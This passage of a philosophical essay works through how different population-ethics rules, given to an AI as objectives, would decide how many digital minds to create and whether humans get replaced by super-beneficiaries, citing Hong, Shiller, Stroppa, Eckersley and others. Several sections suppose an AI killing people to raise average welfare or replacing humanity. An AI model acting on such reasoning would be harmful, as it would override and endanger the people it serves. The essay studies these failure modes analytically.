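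Shulman and Bostrom conclude that avoiding this outcome would take some combination of favouring humans and restricting how fast digital minds reproduce. They don't think the restriction has to be discriminatory, since human societies would probably limit human reproduction too if people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes.

### Letting the AI choose the number

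Suppose no digital minds exist yet and the AI can decide how many to make. Let c be the number of units of resources needed to give a mind a neutral life, meaning one with zero welfare. A mind that gets r units has a welfare of ln(r/c), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit adds less welfare than the one before. The AI has 1,000c units in total. If it makes n minds and divides the resources equally among them, each has a welfare of ln(1,000/n).

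| Rule | Number of minds | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sum | 368 | 1 | 368 |
| Priority, γ = 0.5 | 607 | 0.5 | 303 |
| Sum with a critical level of 1 | 135 | 2 | 271 |
| Average welfare | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

These numbers come from comparing what a new mind gains with what the others lose. Adding a mind takes some resources from all the others, and with this welfare function their combined loss is always about one unit. An AI maximising total welfare should therefore keep adding minds until a newcomer's welfare is only 1. A critical level is the welfare a new life must exceed for its addition to improve the outcome. If that level is 1, a newcomer counts for its welfare minus 1, so the AI should stop when everyone's welfare is 2. An AI maximising average welfare should create one mind and give it all the resources.

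The welfare at which the AI stops doesn't depend on its resources. With a million times as many, maximising the sum would mean creating a million times as many minds, each still at 1, so the extra resources wouldn't make any life better. This result depends on the welfare function. If welfare were r/c − 1, with no diminishing returns, n minds would have a total welfare of 1,000 − n, and the sum would be highest with a single mind at 999.

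Every outcome in the table is perfectly equal, so a measure of inequality scores each of them zero and can't rank them. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, remark that philosophers have said relatively little about egalitarianism when population size can change. They distinguish egalitarians who subtract a penalty for inequality from total welfare and those who subtract it from average welfare. Here the penalty is zero, so the first kind would make 368 minds and the second would make one. The egalitarian view that Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey propose for people who might exist doesn't settle how many to make, because they apply it only when the number of people is fixed.

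The Gini formula is no more definite. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so n minds with welfare w each score n²w, and the AI would make about 607 of them. Dividing the score by n makes no difference in a fixed population, but here it reduces the best number to 368. Dividing it by n² reduces the best number to one. All three versions agree about Nagel's two children, so that case gives no reason to prefer one of them.

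### Why priority favours more minds with less each

Prioritarians give extra weight to welfare at low levels. When the AI can create minds, this weight also applies to the first units of welfare in every new life. Under the square-root rule, one mind with a welfare of 1 adds 1 to the score, while two minds with 0.5 each add about 1.41 in total. The AI therefore creates 239 more minds than it would if it maximised total welfare, and the total is about 65 units lower. The extra minds would otherwise not have existed, and the others end up with half as much welfare, so this doesn't rescue anyone from a bad life.

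The length of lives raises the same difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure could lead people to delete digital minds often and replace them with newer ones. Suppose some hardware can run either one mind for a thousand years or a thousand minds in succession for a year each, with one unit of welfare per year. Total welfare is 1,000 either way. But if priority applies to the welfare of whole lives, the square-root rule gives the long life a score of about 32 and the short lives a combined score of 1,000. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind that dies young when it could have lived long may have an especially strong claim to more time. A prioritarian AI might agree that this mind has a stronger claim than an older one, but still replace it with a new mind.

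A second problem comes from the constant in the formula. If we add a number b to the function g, every mind contributes an extra b to the score. In a fixed population, this raises the score of every outcome equally, so the ranking stays the same. When the population can vary, it rewards or penalises each additional mind. For instance, the curve g(w) = −e^(−w) is negative at every level of welfare, so the AI would make no minds at all, however good their lives could be. Adding 1 gives 1 − e^(−w), which ranks fixed populations in the same way, but the AI would now make 500 minds with a welfare of about 0.69.

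The constant determines the critical level, because a new life improves the outcome only if g(w) is above zero. The isoelastic family has a constant built in, and it gives odd results. At γ = 0.9, the AI makes about 905 minds with a welfare of 0.1 each. At γ = 1, where log w is negative for any welfare below 1, it makes about 171 with a welfare of 1.76 each. When γ is above 1, every positive level of welfare has a negative score, so the AI makes no minds. At γ = 1, the best number of minds also depends on the unit of welfare. Measuring the same lives in units a tenth of the size raises it from about 171 to about 564. Testing values of γ only on fixed populations would not reveal any of these effects.

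It would be better to have one parameter for inequality and another for population size. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, their study of growth and the risk of human extinction from AI, propose a function of this kind. Leaving out its terms for time and extinction risk, the AI maximises

N^ν · u([c₁^μ + c₂^μ + … + c_N^μ]^(1/μ)),

where N is the number of people, c₁ is the first person's consumption, and u converts the combined figure into utility. The parameter μ is at most 1, and lower values mean a stronger aversion to inequality. The parameter ν runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much numbers matter. Growiec and Prettner connect μ = 1 and ν = 1 with Jeremy Bentham's concern for total welfare, and μ = 1 and ν = 0 with John Stuart Mill and average welfare. When ν is 0 and μ falls without limit, only the worst-off person counts. They warn that an AI that maximised average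 welfare might keep the population small by means ranging "from birth control policies to outright killing".

As written, the inequality parameter μ and the population parameter ν aren't fully separate. If N people share 1,000 units of consumption equally and μ is ½, the combined figure is 1,000N, so adding people raises the score even at ν = 0, where population size is not supposed to count. Taking the average of the c^μ terms instead of their sum would fix this. In the resource example, with ln(r/c) as utility, welfare per mind at the best population size would then be 1/ν. That population would be 368 minds at ν = 1, 135 at ν = ½ and 18 at ν = ¼. The inequality parameter would have no effect, as it should when everyone is equal. But somebody would still have to choose ν, and judgements about how to treat people who already exist don't help with that choice. Growiec and Prettner add that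 the AI's parameters are certain to differ from those of some people, so many could fare badly even if its goals were broadly right.

### The Repugnant and Monstrous Conclusions

Derek Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that, for any population of very happy people, some larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare has to accept it. By that measure, 400,000 minds with a welfare of 0.001 each are better than 368 minds with a welfare of 1 each, because the totals are 400 and 368. In the resource example, the AI stopped adding minds well before their lives were barely worth living, but only because running each extra mind used resources.

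Priority makes the conclusion worse. Under the square-root rule, about 11,640 minds with a welfare of 0.001 each are enough to beat the 368, although their total welfare is less than 12. According to Stroppa in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Parfit intended the priority view for fixed populations and suggested not applying it to questions about how many people there should be.

A critical level of 1 avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since each mind at 0.001 lowers the score by 0.999. But it also counts adding a life worth living as a loss if that life's welfare is below 1. Adding a thousand minds with a welfare of 0.5 would lower the score by 500, while adding one mind in torment, at −100, would lower it by only 101. An AI that had to choose between the two would create the tormented mind. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and maximising average welfare leads to it too.

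Stroppa introduces the Monstrous Conclusion, which goes to the other extreme. It holds that for any population, there is a better one consisting of a single individual. This individual resembles Nozick's utility monster but lives alone, so it has taken nothing from anyone and there is no inequality. Two of the usual objections to Nozick's monster therefore don't apply. Stroppa still finds it deeply counterintuitive that one extraordinarily happy being could be better than a hundred billion people with excellent lives.

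If there is no limit to how much welfare one being can have, the total sum, the average, the sum with a critical level and the square-root rule all lead to this conclusion. Under the square-root rule, for example, one mind with a welfare of 136,000 is better than 368 minds with a welfare of 1 each. One could reply that there is such a limit, but Stroppa doesn't think anybody has established this, and wants a theory of population that doesn't rely on it.

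Stroppa's solution, "Asymptotic Prioritarianism", limits how much one individual can add to the score. For example, if a mind with welfare w adds 1 − e^(−w), no single mind can add more than 1. Two minds with a welfare of 1 each add about 1.26 together, which is more than any single utility monster can add.

On this curve, raising someone from 0 to 1 adds 0.63, but the ceiling means that no gain for someone already at 1 can add more than 0.37. The AI would therefore have to choose one unit for the first person over any gain for the second, even a billion units. A curve that flattens more slowly would have the same problem, but at higher levels of welfare.

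Stroppa argues that we can't avoid the Monstrous Conclusion without accepting something similar. Suppose that some population is at least as good as any monster. If its members' lives were made bad enough, a monster would be better. Suppose we then improve their lives in small steps, and give the monster an enormous gain at every step. After a finite number of steps, the population must again be at least as good as the monster, so at least one small improvement must matter as much as a gain of any size to the monster. This seems right to me, and anyone who rejects the Monstrous Conclusion therefore has to accept absolute priority somewhere.

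A ceiling alone still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, so Stroppa suggests combining it with a critical level or something similar. With the curve above and a critical level of 1, the AI in the resource example makes 184 minds, each with a welfare of about 1.69. Neither a lone monster nor a crowd of barely worthwhile lives can be better than every other population. The tormented mind remains a problem because many good lives below the critical level still count as a loss. Stroppa doesn't endorse any complete theory.

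### Impossibility theorems and AI objectives

There is a reason why each repair causes a new problem. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy a short list of conditions that most people find compelling. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies them to AI objectives. One of the simplest uses four conditions. Suppose first that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. Let this happy population be a thousand people with a welfare of 100, and make three changes:

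1. Raise the thousand to 101 and add a very large group of people with a welfare of 1. Everyone who was there before is better off and the new lives are worth living, so the outcome is no worse.
2. Give everyone a welfare of 2. The thousand lose a lot, but if the added group is large enough, its gains and the new equality make the outcome at least as good.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is clearly better.

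The final population is better than the original one. Yet all its members have lives barely worth living, so by the first assumption it can't be better.

Every rule must reject at least one part of this argument. The total sum and total prioritarianism reject the assumption about the happy population, and so accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising average welfare rejects the first change because the new people lower the average. A critical level of, say, 5 also rejects it, because it counts each new person as a loss.

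Eckersley argues that learning an objective from people wouldn't avoid the problem. If the AI ends up with a complete ranking of outcomes, the theorem applies to that ranking wherever it came from. Idealised people would face the same choice between the conditions, though after reflection they might find one easier to give up. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build in one of the bad conclusions now, given how little agreement there is about which to accept.

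Eckersley recommends that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives have uncertain objectives. An AI could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or be 70% confident that one is better. He proves that at least two comparisons in a cycle like the one above must be uncertain. If the three changes are all definite, they imply that the last population is better than the first, which leaves no room for doubt about the remaining comparison.

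An incomplete ranking can still rule out many options. Suppose the AI in the resource example is unsure whether the critical level is 0, 1 or something in between, and ranks one outcome above another only if it is better at every level in that range. It can't choose between populations of 135 to 368 minds, because each size is best at some critical level. But it ranks 607 minds below 368, and a single mind below 135.

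The right choice for the AI inside that range is harder to identify. Eckersley suggests several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking for human supervision and choosing at random, and admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing looks like a poor choice here, since it means making no minds, which is worse than making 135 at every critical level in the range.

### Populations that the AI can't affect

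The average rule makes the value of a new life depend on how everyone else fares, including people who died long ago. Parfit objected that research on the ancient Egyptians can't be relevant to whether we should have children. Egalitarian rules face a similar complaint, since applying them requires knowing the welfare of people whom the choice doesn't affect.

Tarsney and Thomas show that these rules become simpler if the unaffected population is large enough. Adding people to a huge population barely changes its average, so the average rule behaves like a sum with a critical level equal to the average welfare of that background population. If the resource example also includes many bystanders whose average welfare is 1, the average rule recommends making about 135 minds. Even six such bystanders are enough to overturn the original recommendation to make one mind, since making 135 then gives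 an overall average of 1.96, while making one gives 1.84.

The Egyptians still affect the result. If the bystanders' average welfare were 0, the best number of minds would be close to 368, and if it were 5, the AI would make only two.

Egalitarian rules that subtract a penalty for inequality behave like prioritarian ones when there is a large background population. Suppose the penalty is a quarter of the average welfare gap between pairs of people, multiplied by the number of people, and nearly everyone has a welfare of 50. Each unit a person gains below 50 counts for about 1.5, because it narrows the gap with nearly everyone else, while each unit gained above 50 counts for about 0.5, because it widens that gap. These weights stay almost the same whatever happens to the few people the choice affects, so the AI can compare options by adding up weighted welfare, as a prioritarian would.

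If the weights in a rank-weighted rule level off above zero, and nobody the choice affects is worse off than the worst-off bystander, the rule approaches the plain total sum. If each step up the ranking instead multiplies the weight by a constant fraction, such as 0.9, the rule approaches a form of leximin. Its critical level is the highest welfare in the background population, so creating a mind slightly worse off than the best-off bystander counts as a loss. Tarsney and Thomas regard this as extreme and implausible.

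Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is considerably larger than the present human one, since at any time in recent history the Earth has had quintillions of insects and other animals. But the results require the background population to be large relative to the population the AI can affect. If the AI could create a vast number of digital minds, those minds would not belong to the background. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate by Bostrom that our civilisation could eventually support at least 10^52 simulated human lives. Even all the animals that have ever lived on Earth might be few by comparison, and an egalitarian AI could then act very differently from a prioritarian one.

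### Whether exact duplicates count separately

All these figures count every copy as a separate being. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. They endorse the principle that beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. We can use that principle to decide how to treat each copy, but not whether two identical copies are one person or two.

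A million copies that run the same program on the same inputs would have exactly the same experiences. If identical experiences count only once, the AI gains nothing by running more than one copy. But if it made a trivial detail different for each copy, such as the colour of a wall, they would count as a million lives. It is hard to believe that so much value could depend on the colour of a wall, which is a reason to count every copy's experiences. The AI would then have no reason to prefer a million different lives to one equally good life repeated a million times.

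Even if we count every copy's experiences, we have to decide whether they belong to one life or to many. The answer doesn't change the total, but it matters a great deal to a prioritarian. If each copy has a welfare of 1, the square-root rule gives a million separate people a score of 1,000,000 but one person with a million instances a score of only 1,000. At γ = 1, a human who shares resources with the copies gets half the resources if the copies count as one person, and about a millionth if they count as a million people.

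Once the copies' experiences differ, treating them as one person becomes less plausible. If one copy is suffering and another is happy, the happy copy's pleasure doesn't compensate the suffering one, which is what prioritarians say about any two people. But if the copies differ only slightly, it isn't clear whether one life has become two.

We also need to know how to count people before they are copied. Some philosophers hold that a person who will split into two was two people all along, sharing one body until the split. Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, show what can follow from this view. Six apparent people are sharing a pie. A person's first slice, a sixth of the pie, gives them 32 units of welfare, and each further slice adds half as much as the one before, so the whole pie gives 63. One of the six announces that doctors will divide him into a hundred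 people next week.

On this view, a hundred people are already sitting in his chair, and all of them will enjoy whatever he eats. Dividing the pie equally gives 105 people 32 units each, for a total of 3,360. Giving him the whole pie gives the hundred people in his chair 63 units each, for a total of 6,300, and raises average welfare from 32 to 60. So he should get the whole pie, whether the aim is to maximise total or average welfare, even though he will have finished and forgotten it before the operation.

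A digital mind could make the same argument by arranging to be copied next week. One possible reply is to count experiences instead of people, since there is only one experience of eating the pie. Someone who adds up welfare from moment to moment can easily accept this, though it will not satisfy those who think the value of a life is more than the sum of its parts. Prioritarians about whole lives will find it harder to accept, because they need to know whose life an experience belongs to before they can weight it.

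Minds that change gradually cause a further problem. Briggs and Nolan discuss David Lewis's example of Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and whose memories and character change completely every 137 years. Suppose a person is a stretch of life whose parts are all closely enough connected in memory and character, and that can't be extended without breaking that connection. Then every 137-year stretch is a different person. If time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many people overlap at his 300th birthday. If all their lives are good, their total welfare is already infinite, and bringing them a cake doesn't increase it. A digital mind that kept updating itself for centuries could raise the same problem.

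Copying also makes it difficult to separate helping existing people from creating new ones. An AI that splits a mind in two might be giving one existing mind two futures, or it might be creating an extra person. The difference matters on "person-affecting" views, which could oblige an AI to help a digital mind without obliging it to make another. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses cases of people who split to argue that these views either face their own versions of their rivals' problems or are less person-affecting than they seemed.

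## Whether any of the rules keeps humans from being replaced

If an AI chooses how many minds to create and how many of them are human, the best number of humans could be zero. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) argues that nearly every standard way of ranking populations by welfare favours a world of super-beneficiaries without any humans. He thinks this conclusion is wrong and proposes a new rule to avoid it. He assumes that only welfare has value and that the right act depends only on how good its consequences are, which makes the conclusion harder to avoid. He doesn't think the alternatives to these assumptions are obviously false, but he wants people who accept the assumptions to have a reason to side with humanity too.

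### A hundred swaps

Hong supposes that the resources for one happy human life could sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare. Under his principle of Beneficent Replacement, replacing one happy human with ten such beings always makes a population better.

In a world where 100 humans use all the resources, the first swap leaves 99 humans and ten super-beneficiaries, the second leaves 98 and twenty, and the hundredth leaves 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. If every swap is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final world is better than the first and every mixture in between. Anyone who rejects that conclusion but keeps transitivity must say that at least one swap is not an improvement.

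The table gives each human a welfare of 1 and each super-beneficiary a welfare of 100.

| Swaps made | Total | Average | Sum of square roots | Gini, equal equivalent | Average minus half the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,099 | 10.1 | 199 | 1.8 | −4.2 |
| 50 | 50,050 | 91 | 5,050 | 82.8 | 76.8 |
| 99 | 99,001 | 99.9 | 9,901 | 99.8 | 98.3 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

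The total and the average rise with every swap. Under the square-root rule, a human adds 1 to the score and ten super-beneficiaries add 10 each, so priority makes each swap less valuable but still an improvement. Hong points out that ignoring all welfare above the human maximum wouldn't prevent replacement either, because ten beings at the maximum still count for more than one.

A swap still raises the score at any critical level below 111. Above 111, swaps lower the score, but that level is higher than even the super-beneficiaries' welfare, so every life in the example counts as a loss and an empty world would be best.

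The isoelastic family has an exception that Hong doesn't discuss. Between γ = 1 and γ = 1.5, every life here scores below zero, and ten super-beneficiaries lower the score by more than one human does, so replacing one human with ten of them makes the outcome worse. This doesn't protect humans, though, because an empty world would still score best.

### Equality at both ends

Hong's survey leaves out egalitarian views, which might seem to do better. The first swap turns a perfectly equal world into one where ten beings have 100 times as much welfare as everyone else. If an egalitarian scores each world by its average welfare minus half the standard deviation, the swap lowers the score from 1 to −4.2, so they can deny Beneficent Replacement.

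This resistance ends with the second swap, which raises the score, and after the third the score is higher than it was at the start. More importantly, an AI could compare the first and last worlds directly. The world of 1,000 super-beneficiaries is exactly as equal as the world of 100 humans, and everyone in it is far better off, so any egalitarian who also cares about average or total welfare will rank it higher.

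Inequality gives the AI an extra reason to replace the last human. When one human remains among 990 super-beneficiaries, the final swap raises average welfare by only 0.1 but raises the score by about 1.7, almost entirely because it removes the one being who is worse off than the rest.

The Gini rule accepts every swap, including the first. A rank-weighted average can't fall below the welfare of the worst-off person, and a swap leaves each remaining human at 1.

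An egalitarian could reply that the welfare of past humans counts too. Suppose 10,000 past humans each had a welfare of 1. Subtracting half the standard deviation then gives the all-super-beneficiary future a score of −4.2, while a future of 100 more humans at 1 keeps the score at 1. But the same rule also gives a lower score when humans improve their own lives. If those 100 future humans had a welfare of 100 each, the score would be −2.9, again because they would be so much better off than their ancestors. An egalitarian who rejects replacement on these grounds would also have to object to most moral and material progress.

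### Whether creating a happy being benefits anyone

Person-affecting views start from the idea that we should make people happy rather than create additional happy people. On these views, coming into existence does not make a super-beneficiary better off, because otherwise there would have been nobody to be better or worse off.

Hong distinguishes a strong version from a weak one. On the strong version, one world is better than another only if somebody is better off in it. Nobody gains from a swap in this sense, so Beneficent Replacement is false. On the weak version, whether somebody is better off is only one respect in which worlds can be better or worse. A swap is no improvement in that respect, but it may still be better overall because total and average welfare are so much higher.

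The weak version exists because the strong one has trouble with future generations. In an example that goes back to Parfit, we can conserve the environment, which gives both present and future people 100, or exploit it, which gives present people 110 and future people 50. Because the choice also affects who will be born, the people at 50 would never have existed if we had conserved. Exploiting therefore isn't worse for them, and on the strong version it isn't worse at all, which most people find hard to accept.

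The strong version also blocks the swaps only by making the populations incomparable. Suppose one of the new beings, whom Hong calls "Super Siri", could be 100 times happier than the others. Making Super Siri happier would improve the world after the swap, since somebody in it would gain. If the worlds before and after an ordinary swap were equally good, this improved world would have to be better than the world before the swap. But the strong version can't count it as better, because Super Siri didn't exist before the swap and nobody else is better off. So the worlds before and after an ordinary swap can't be equally good, and the only remaining possibility is that they are incomparable.

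An AI with this objective would have no reason either to replace humans or to keep the species going. It would have a reason not to kill anyone, because a person who dies early is worse off than if she had lived. But it would have no such reason to ensure that her grandchildren are born, because on this view a child who never exists loses nothing.

Shulman and Bostrom identify two further gaps in the protection that person-affecting views give humans. An existing digital mind could become a super-beneficiary by moving to faster hardware, and a person-affecting AI would have to give that gain full weight because the mind already exists. Some asymmetric versions, which deny that we have reason to add happy lives, still require the future's total welfare to stay above zero. If some future beings would suffer badly, those views could call for creating large numbers of super-beneficiaries to offset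 the suffering.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar offers a more direct reason not to create them. As Shulman and Bostrom report his argument, "posthumans" with greater moral status, power or potential for welfare would have a dominant claim to scarce resources, and humans would have to give way. We therefore have a moral reason not to create such beings. This is an uncomfortable conclusion, because Agar accepts that their claims would be serious, and we would be preventing extremely good lives because we would owe those beings too much. The reason may also hold only for humans. An AI that was impartial between humans and possible super-beneficiaries would count the loss to humans as one item in the total.

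### Priority for groups

Hong's own rule gives priority to worse-off groups. He motivates it with cases in which a group's welfare seems to matter separately. In one case, two equally qualified and equally well-off people apply for a job, and one belongs to a historically marginalised group. Many people think hiring that person would do more good. In another, a shopping mall would give 1,000 humans one unit of welfare a year each but destroy the habitat of the last 100 polar bears, who would otherwise have five units each. Building the mall would produce twice as much welfare, yet it seems worse than saving the polar bears.

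Group prioritarianism first adds up the welfare within each group and then applies the concave function g to the group totals:

W = g(total human welfare) + g(total super-beneficiary welfare).

The two groups divide resources as one human and one super-beneficiary did under ordinary priority. At a conversion rate of 1,000, humanity gets about 0.1% with the square root and exactly half with the logarithm. Hong found the same share for the square root and puts the logarithmic split at close to 50–50. Unlike under ordinary priority, copying doesn't shrink the human share, because a million super-beneficiaries count as one group and receive what a single one would.

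The choice of g matters even more than those percentages suggest. In the sequence that began with 100 humans, all the later swaps still raise the score under the square root, including the last. One human and 990 super-beneficiaries score 315.6, while 1,000 super-beneficiaries alone score 316.2. The score would be highest with about a tenth of a human. The square-root rule protects the last human only if the original population is larger than about 250. Under the logarithm, swaps stop raising the score after the fiftieth.

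Creating a new group can also raise the square-root score. Suppose a single group has a total welfare of 1,000, and someone divides it by slightly oppressing its bald members, leaving them with a total of 499 and the others with 500. The score rises from 31.6 to 44.7, although nobody has gained. To prevent this, Hong proposes that populations containing different groups are incomparable. Under this principle, creating super-beneficiaries doesn't make the world better, just as creating a person doesn't on the strong person-affecting view.

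Humanity already exists, so it counts as a group in every future we can choose, even one in which it dies out. A future where humans live alongside super-beneficiaries therefore contains the same two groups as one where super-beneficiaries replace humans, and the AI can rank the first above the second. Neither is comparable with a future that contains only humans. Hong admits that the principle has a drawback, since it implies that dividing people by oppression makes the world neither better nor worse. A weaker principle could count the oppression as making the world worse, but it would also allow the gain in total welfare to outweigh the loss of humanity.

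### How the groups are drawn

How the rule ranks worlds depends on how beings are divided into groups. If every individual is a group, the rule becomes ordinary priority. If all beings form one group and we add up welfare within it, the AI ranks worlds by total welfare.

Hong suggests that the relevant groups are usually those that help explain large differences in welfare. Being human or a super-beneficiary clearly helps explain them, but having a surname that begins with K does not. He also considers a gerrymandered group, the people with exactly as much welfare as Bob, and rejects it because nobody thinks a benefit matters more merely because it goes to a member of that group. He argues that we learn which groups are relevant partly from our judgements about redistribution. He compares this to David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, in which our judgements about what would have happened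 help settle which possible worlds are similar to ours.

That method may be reasonable for a philosopher building a theory, but it is a weak basis for an AI's objective. If we count humans as a group because we judge that they should keep a share, the rule restates that judgement without justifying it. The method is also little help to an AI facing new cases. For example, a digital copy of a human brain, running a thousand times faster than the original, could belong to either group.

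Humans' share also depends on the number of digital groups. Shulman and Bostrom note that some digital minds could differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. With the logarithm, every group gets an equal share, so humans would get a tenth of the resources if there were nine kinds of digital mind, and a thousandth if there were 999. Hong considers an argument in which each swap introduces a new group, and replies that we couldn't really do this because we would have to treat each group completely differently in social terms. Creating new groups might be less difficult for designers who can choose a mind's whole psychology.

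### Past welfare and the neglected masses

Group totals can include the dead. Hong imagines two equally well-off people, Asim, who is Egyptian, and Brandon, who is not. If the ancient Egyptians had a golden age, giving a chocolate bar to Brandon may do more good than giving it to Asim. Hong regards this sensitivity to history as an advantage, because it explains why a formerly oppressed group can still have a claim to reparations after its members have caught up.

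Counting past welfare is dangerous for humanity as a whole, because a newly created group has no past welfare to count against it. Suppose the AI has 100 units to divide, the logarithm applies, and past humans already enjoyed as much welfare as 50 units would give humans now. The human share drops from 50 units to 25. If past welfare was worth 100 units or more, living humans get nothing. Under the square root, past welfare worth a tenth of a unit is enough to eliminate their share. Hong could count only present and future welfare when dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries, but then he would lose his explanation of reparations.

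In his last objection, he compares two groups: The Few, a handful of extremely well-off royals, and The Masses, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. The Masses can have more total welfare, which makes them the better-off group. If g is concave enough, creating one more royal with an okay life is then better than doubling the welfare of everyone in The Masses.

The square root and the logarithm don't produce this exact result, because under both of them doubling a large total always counts for a lot. But a slight variation causes trouble for the logarithm. Suppose The Few are ten people with 100 each, and The Masses are a trillion people with 0.001 each. Adding a new royal with 20 raises the score by 0.020, while a 1% improvement for all trillion people raises it by 0.010. The AI would therefore choose 20 units of welfare for one new royal over ten million units spread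 among The Masses.

Hong offers two replies. The first replaces the total within each group with Thomas Hurka's "variable value" measure, which behaves like the total for small populations and more like the average for large ones. The second accepts the result. Humans are The Few compared with insects and The Masses compared with super-beneficiaries, so a rule that always favoured either side would leave us with nothing. He concludes that "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival." That explains why a human might want the rule, but it gives no argument to someone who doubts that human survival justifies those sacrifices.

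### Partiality in another form

Group prioritarianism is impartial in the sense that it doesn't mention humans and would favour super-beneficiaries if they were the worse-off group. But it treats two individuals whose lives are equally good differently if they belong to different groups. After an even split under the logarithm, a unit of welfare for a human counts 1,000 times as much as a unit for a super-beneficiary. This is true even for an unlucky member of the digital group whose welfare is below the human average, and Hong accepts that a small benefit to the better-off human can then outweigh a large one to the worse-off digital individual.

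In the job case, group membership seemed relevant because of a history of injustice. Super-beneficiaries have done humans no injustice by being cheap to run. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether special privileges for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and recommend looking closely at how people once used similar positions to justify oppression. They also consider a principle that lets us favour those closer to our communities. It wouldn't favour all humans over all digital minds, because someone's AI assistant may be closer to them than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

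Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, defends partiality. He argues that an agent should maximise the sum of c × w across beings, where w is a being's welfare and c is its connectedness, meaning how much of the agent's pattern of memories, values and relationships that being carries. A community has such a pattern too. He asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a digital utility monster, and answers that the sale would betray the community whose pattern the mayor is supposed to protect.

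Connectedness also penalizes redundancy. In Hendrycks's simplified formula, a pattern consists of independent pieces of information, and all carriers of a piece share the credit for it equally. Each piece therefore contributes its size times the average welfare of its carriers. A hundred trillion barely happy AIs would lower that average, so replacing a happy humanity with them would be a loss.

The formula gives much less protection against beings who are happier than we are. If humans have a welfare of 1 and their successors have 100, replacing all humans raises the score once the successors carry more than 1% of the community's pattern. Hendrycks expects mass-produced AIs to share almost none of our history, and he would discount knowledge common to all minds. But successors who had carefully learned a community's history could easily pass 1%, and he wants AIs to become part of our communities.

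A designer could also keep the ranking of outcomes but forbid the AI to act on it. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers an AI that could use the resources for 100 happy humans to create a million super-beneficiaries who are ten times happier. Training it to believe that humans are more valuable could backfire, because it might conclude that their value lies in their DNA and replace them with creatures that have human DNA but no feelings. The paper's alternative is to give the AI an absolute duty not to cause human extinction, even if it still believes that the super-beneficiaries would be better. Such a duty would stop the AI from killing us, but it is less clear whether it would stop the AI from helping a humanity that had decided to die out.

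### The case for replacement

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that choosing to die out could be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do. Shiller assumes we will be able to build minds with every morally relevant capacity we have, including love and artistic insight, but without our cruelty, ageing and disease. Most people think it is wrong to harm future generations badly for a small benefit to ourselves, even when our choice changes who will exist. If so, Shiller argues, we should also make small sacrifices to give future generations much better lives. He concludes that our successors should be artificial if artificial beings would live much better lives with the same resources.

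He rules out force and suicide. Humans could have fewer children in each generation, and the last of them would have their artificial successors for company. He doesn't claim that anyone would have a duty to take part, and he would let people who want children have them. This removes the most obvious objections, since nobody dies early or loses a right. A strong person-affecting view still gives no reason to do it, and gives a reason against it only if the people alive at the time suffer.

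Much depends on whether the harm to those people would really be small. Someone who has worked for a language, a religion or a family line may care deeply about its future, and on a preference theory of welfare, its disappearance could make their life go worse. Shiller compares attachment to our species with biases in favour of one's own sex or race. The comparison is fair if the attachment is to human biology, but weaker if it is to particular projects and relationships. Even then, artificial successors might carry on many of the projects. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, considers the less peaceful case of an AI with the wrong values, and calls the question whether and why our extinction would be bad "deceptively complex".

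Shiller also answers the argument from diversity by saying that designed minds could vary far more than humans do, and that if the survival of a species has value in itself, a token number of humans in small communities would secure it. In practice, this is close to what Hong's rule recommends with the square root, which gives humanity 0.1% of the resources. Only a more concave function, such as the logarithm, would make the rule's recommendation very different from the replacement Shiller advocates.

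## Whose idealised wishes count, and what they might choose

When one human and one super-beneficiary divide 100 units of resources, maximising the total sum gives the super-beneficiary everything, while leximin gives the human 99.9 units. If each voted for its own welfare, the human would choose leximin and the super-beneficiary would choose the total sum. So if an AI leaves the choice of rule to idealised wishes, as CEV would, the result may depend on who is in the extrapolation base (the beings whose wishes it consults) and how much weight each gets.

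### How CEV weighs people

Yudkowsky would start with the billions of people alive today and let them decide later whether to add anyone else, such as chimpanzees. The programmers would have no extra vote. They could refuse to run the AI if they disliked where it was heading, but they couldn't adjust the result. He would let them try about three starting procedures, and picking one of three gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future.

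He also dislikes the idea of giving wise and kind people a larger vote. Somebody would have to define wisdom, and programmers who did so would be taking over the world indirectly. He would rather extrapolate everyone towards being wiser.

An equal vote doesn't guarantee equal influence. In the 2004 proposal, the AI acts where idealised wishes agree. Agreement counts for more when more people share a wish, feel it more strongly or have a more settled philosophy behind it, and preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. In Yudkowsky's example, 10% of humanity could block 60%. If influence is the number of people multiplied by the strength of their wish, each member of that minority would have to care six times as much as each member of the majority.

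Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky began to worry that these rules might make it too hard for people to replace the starting procedure with a better one, and he demoted them to features that humanity might choose later.

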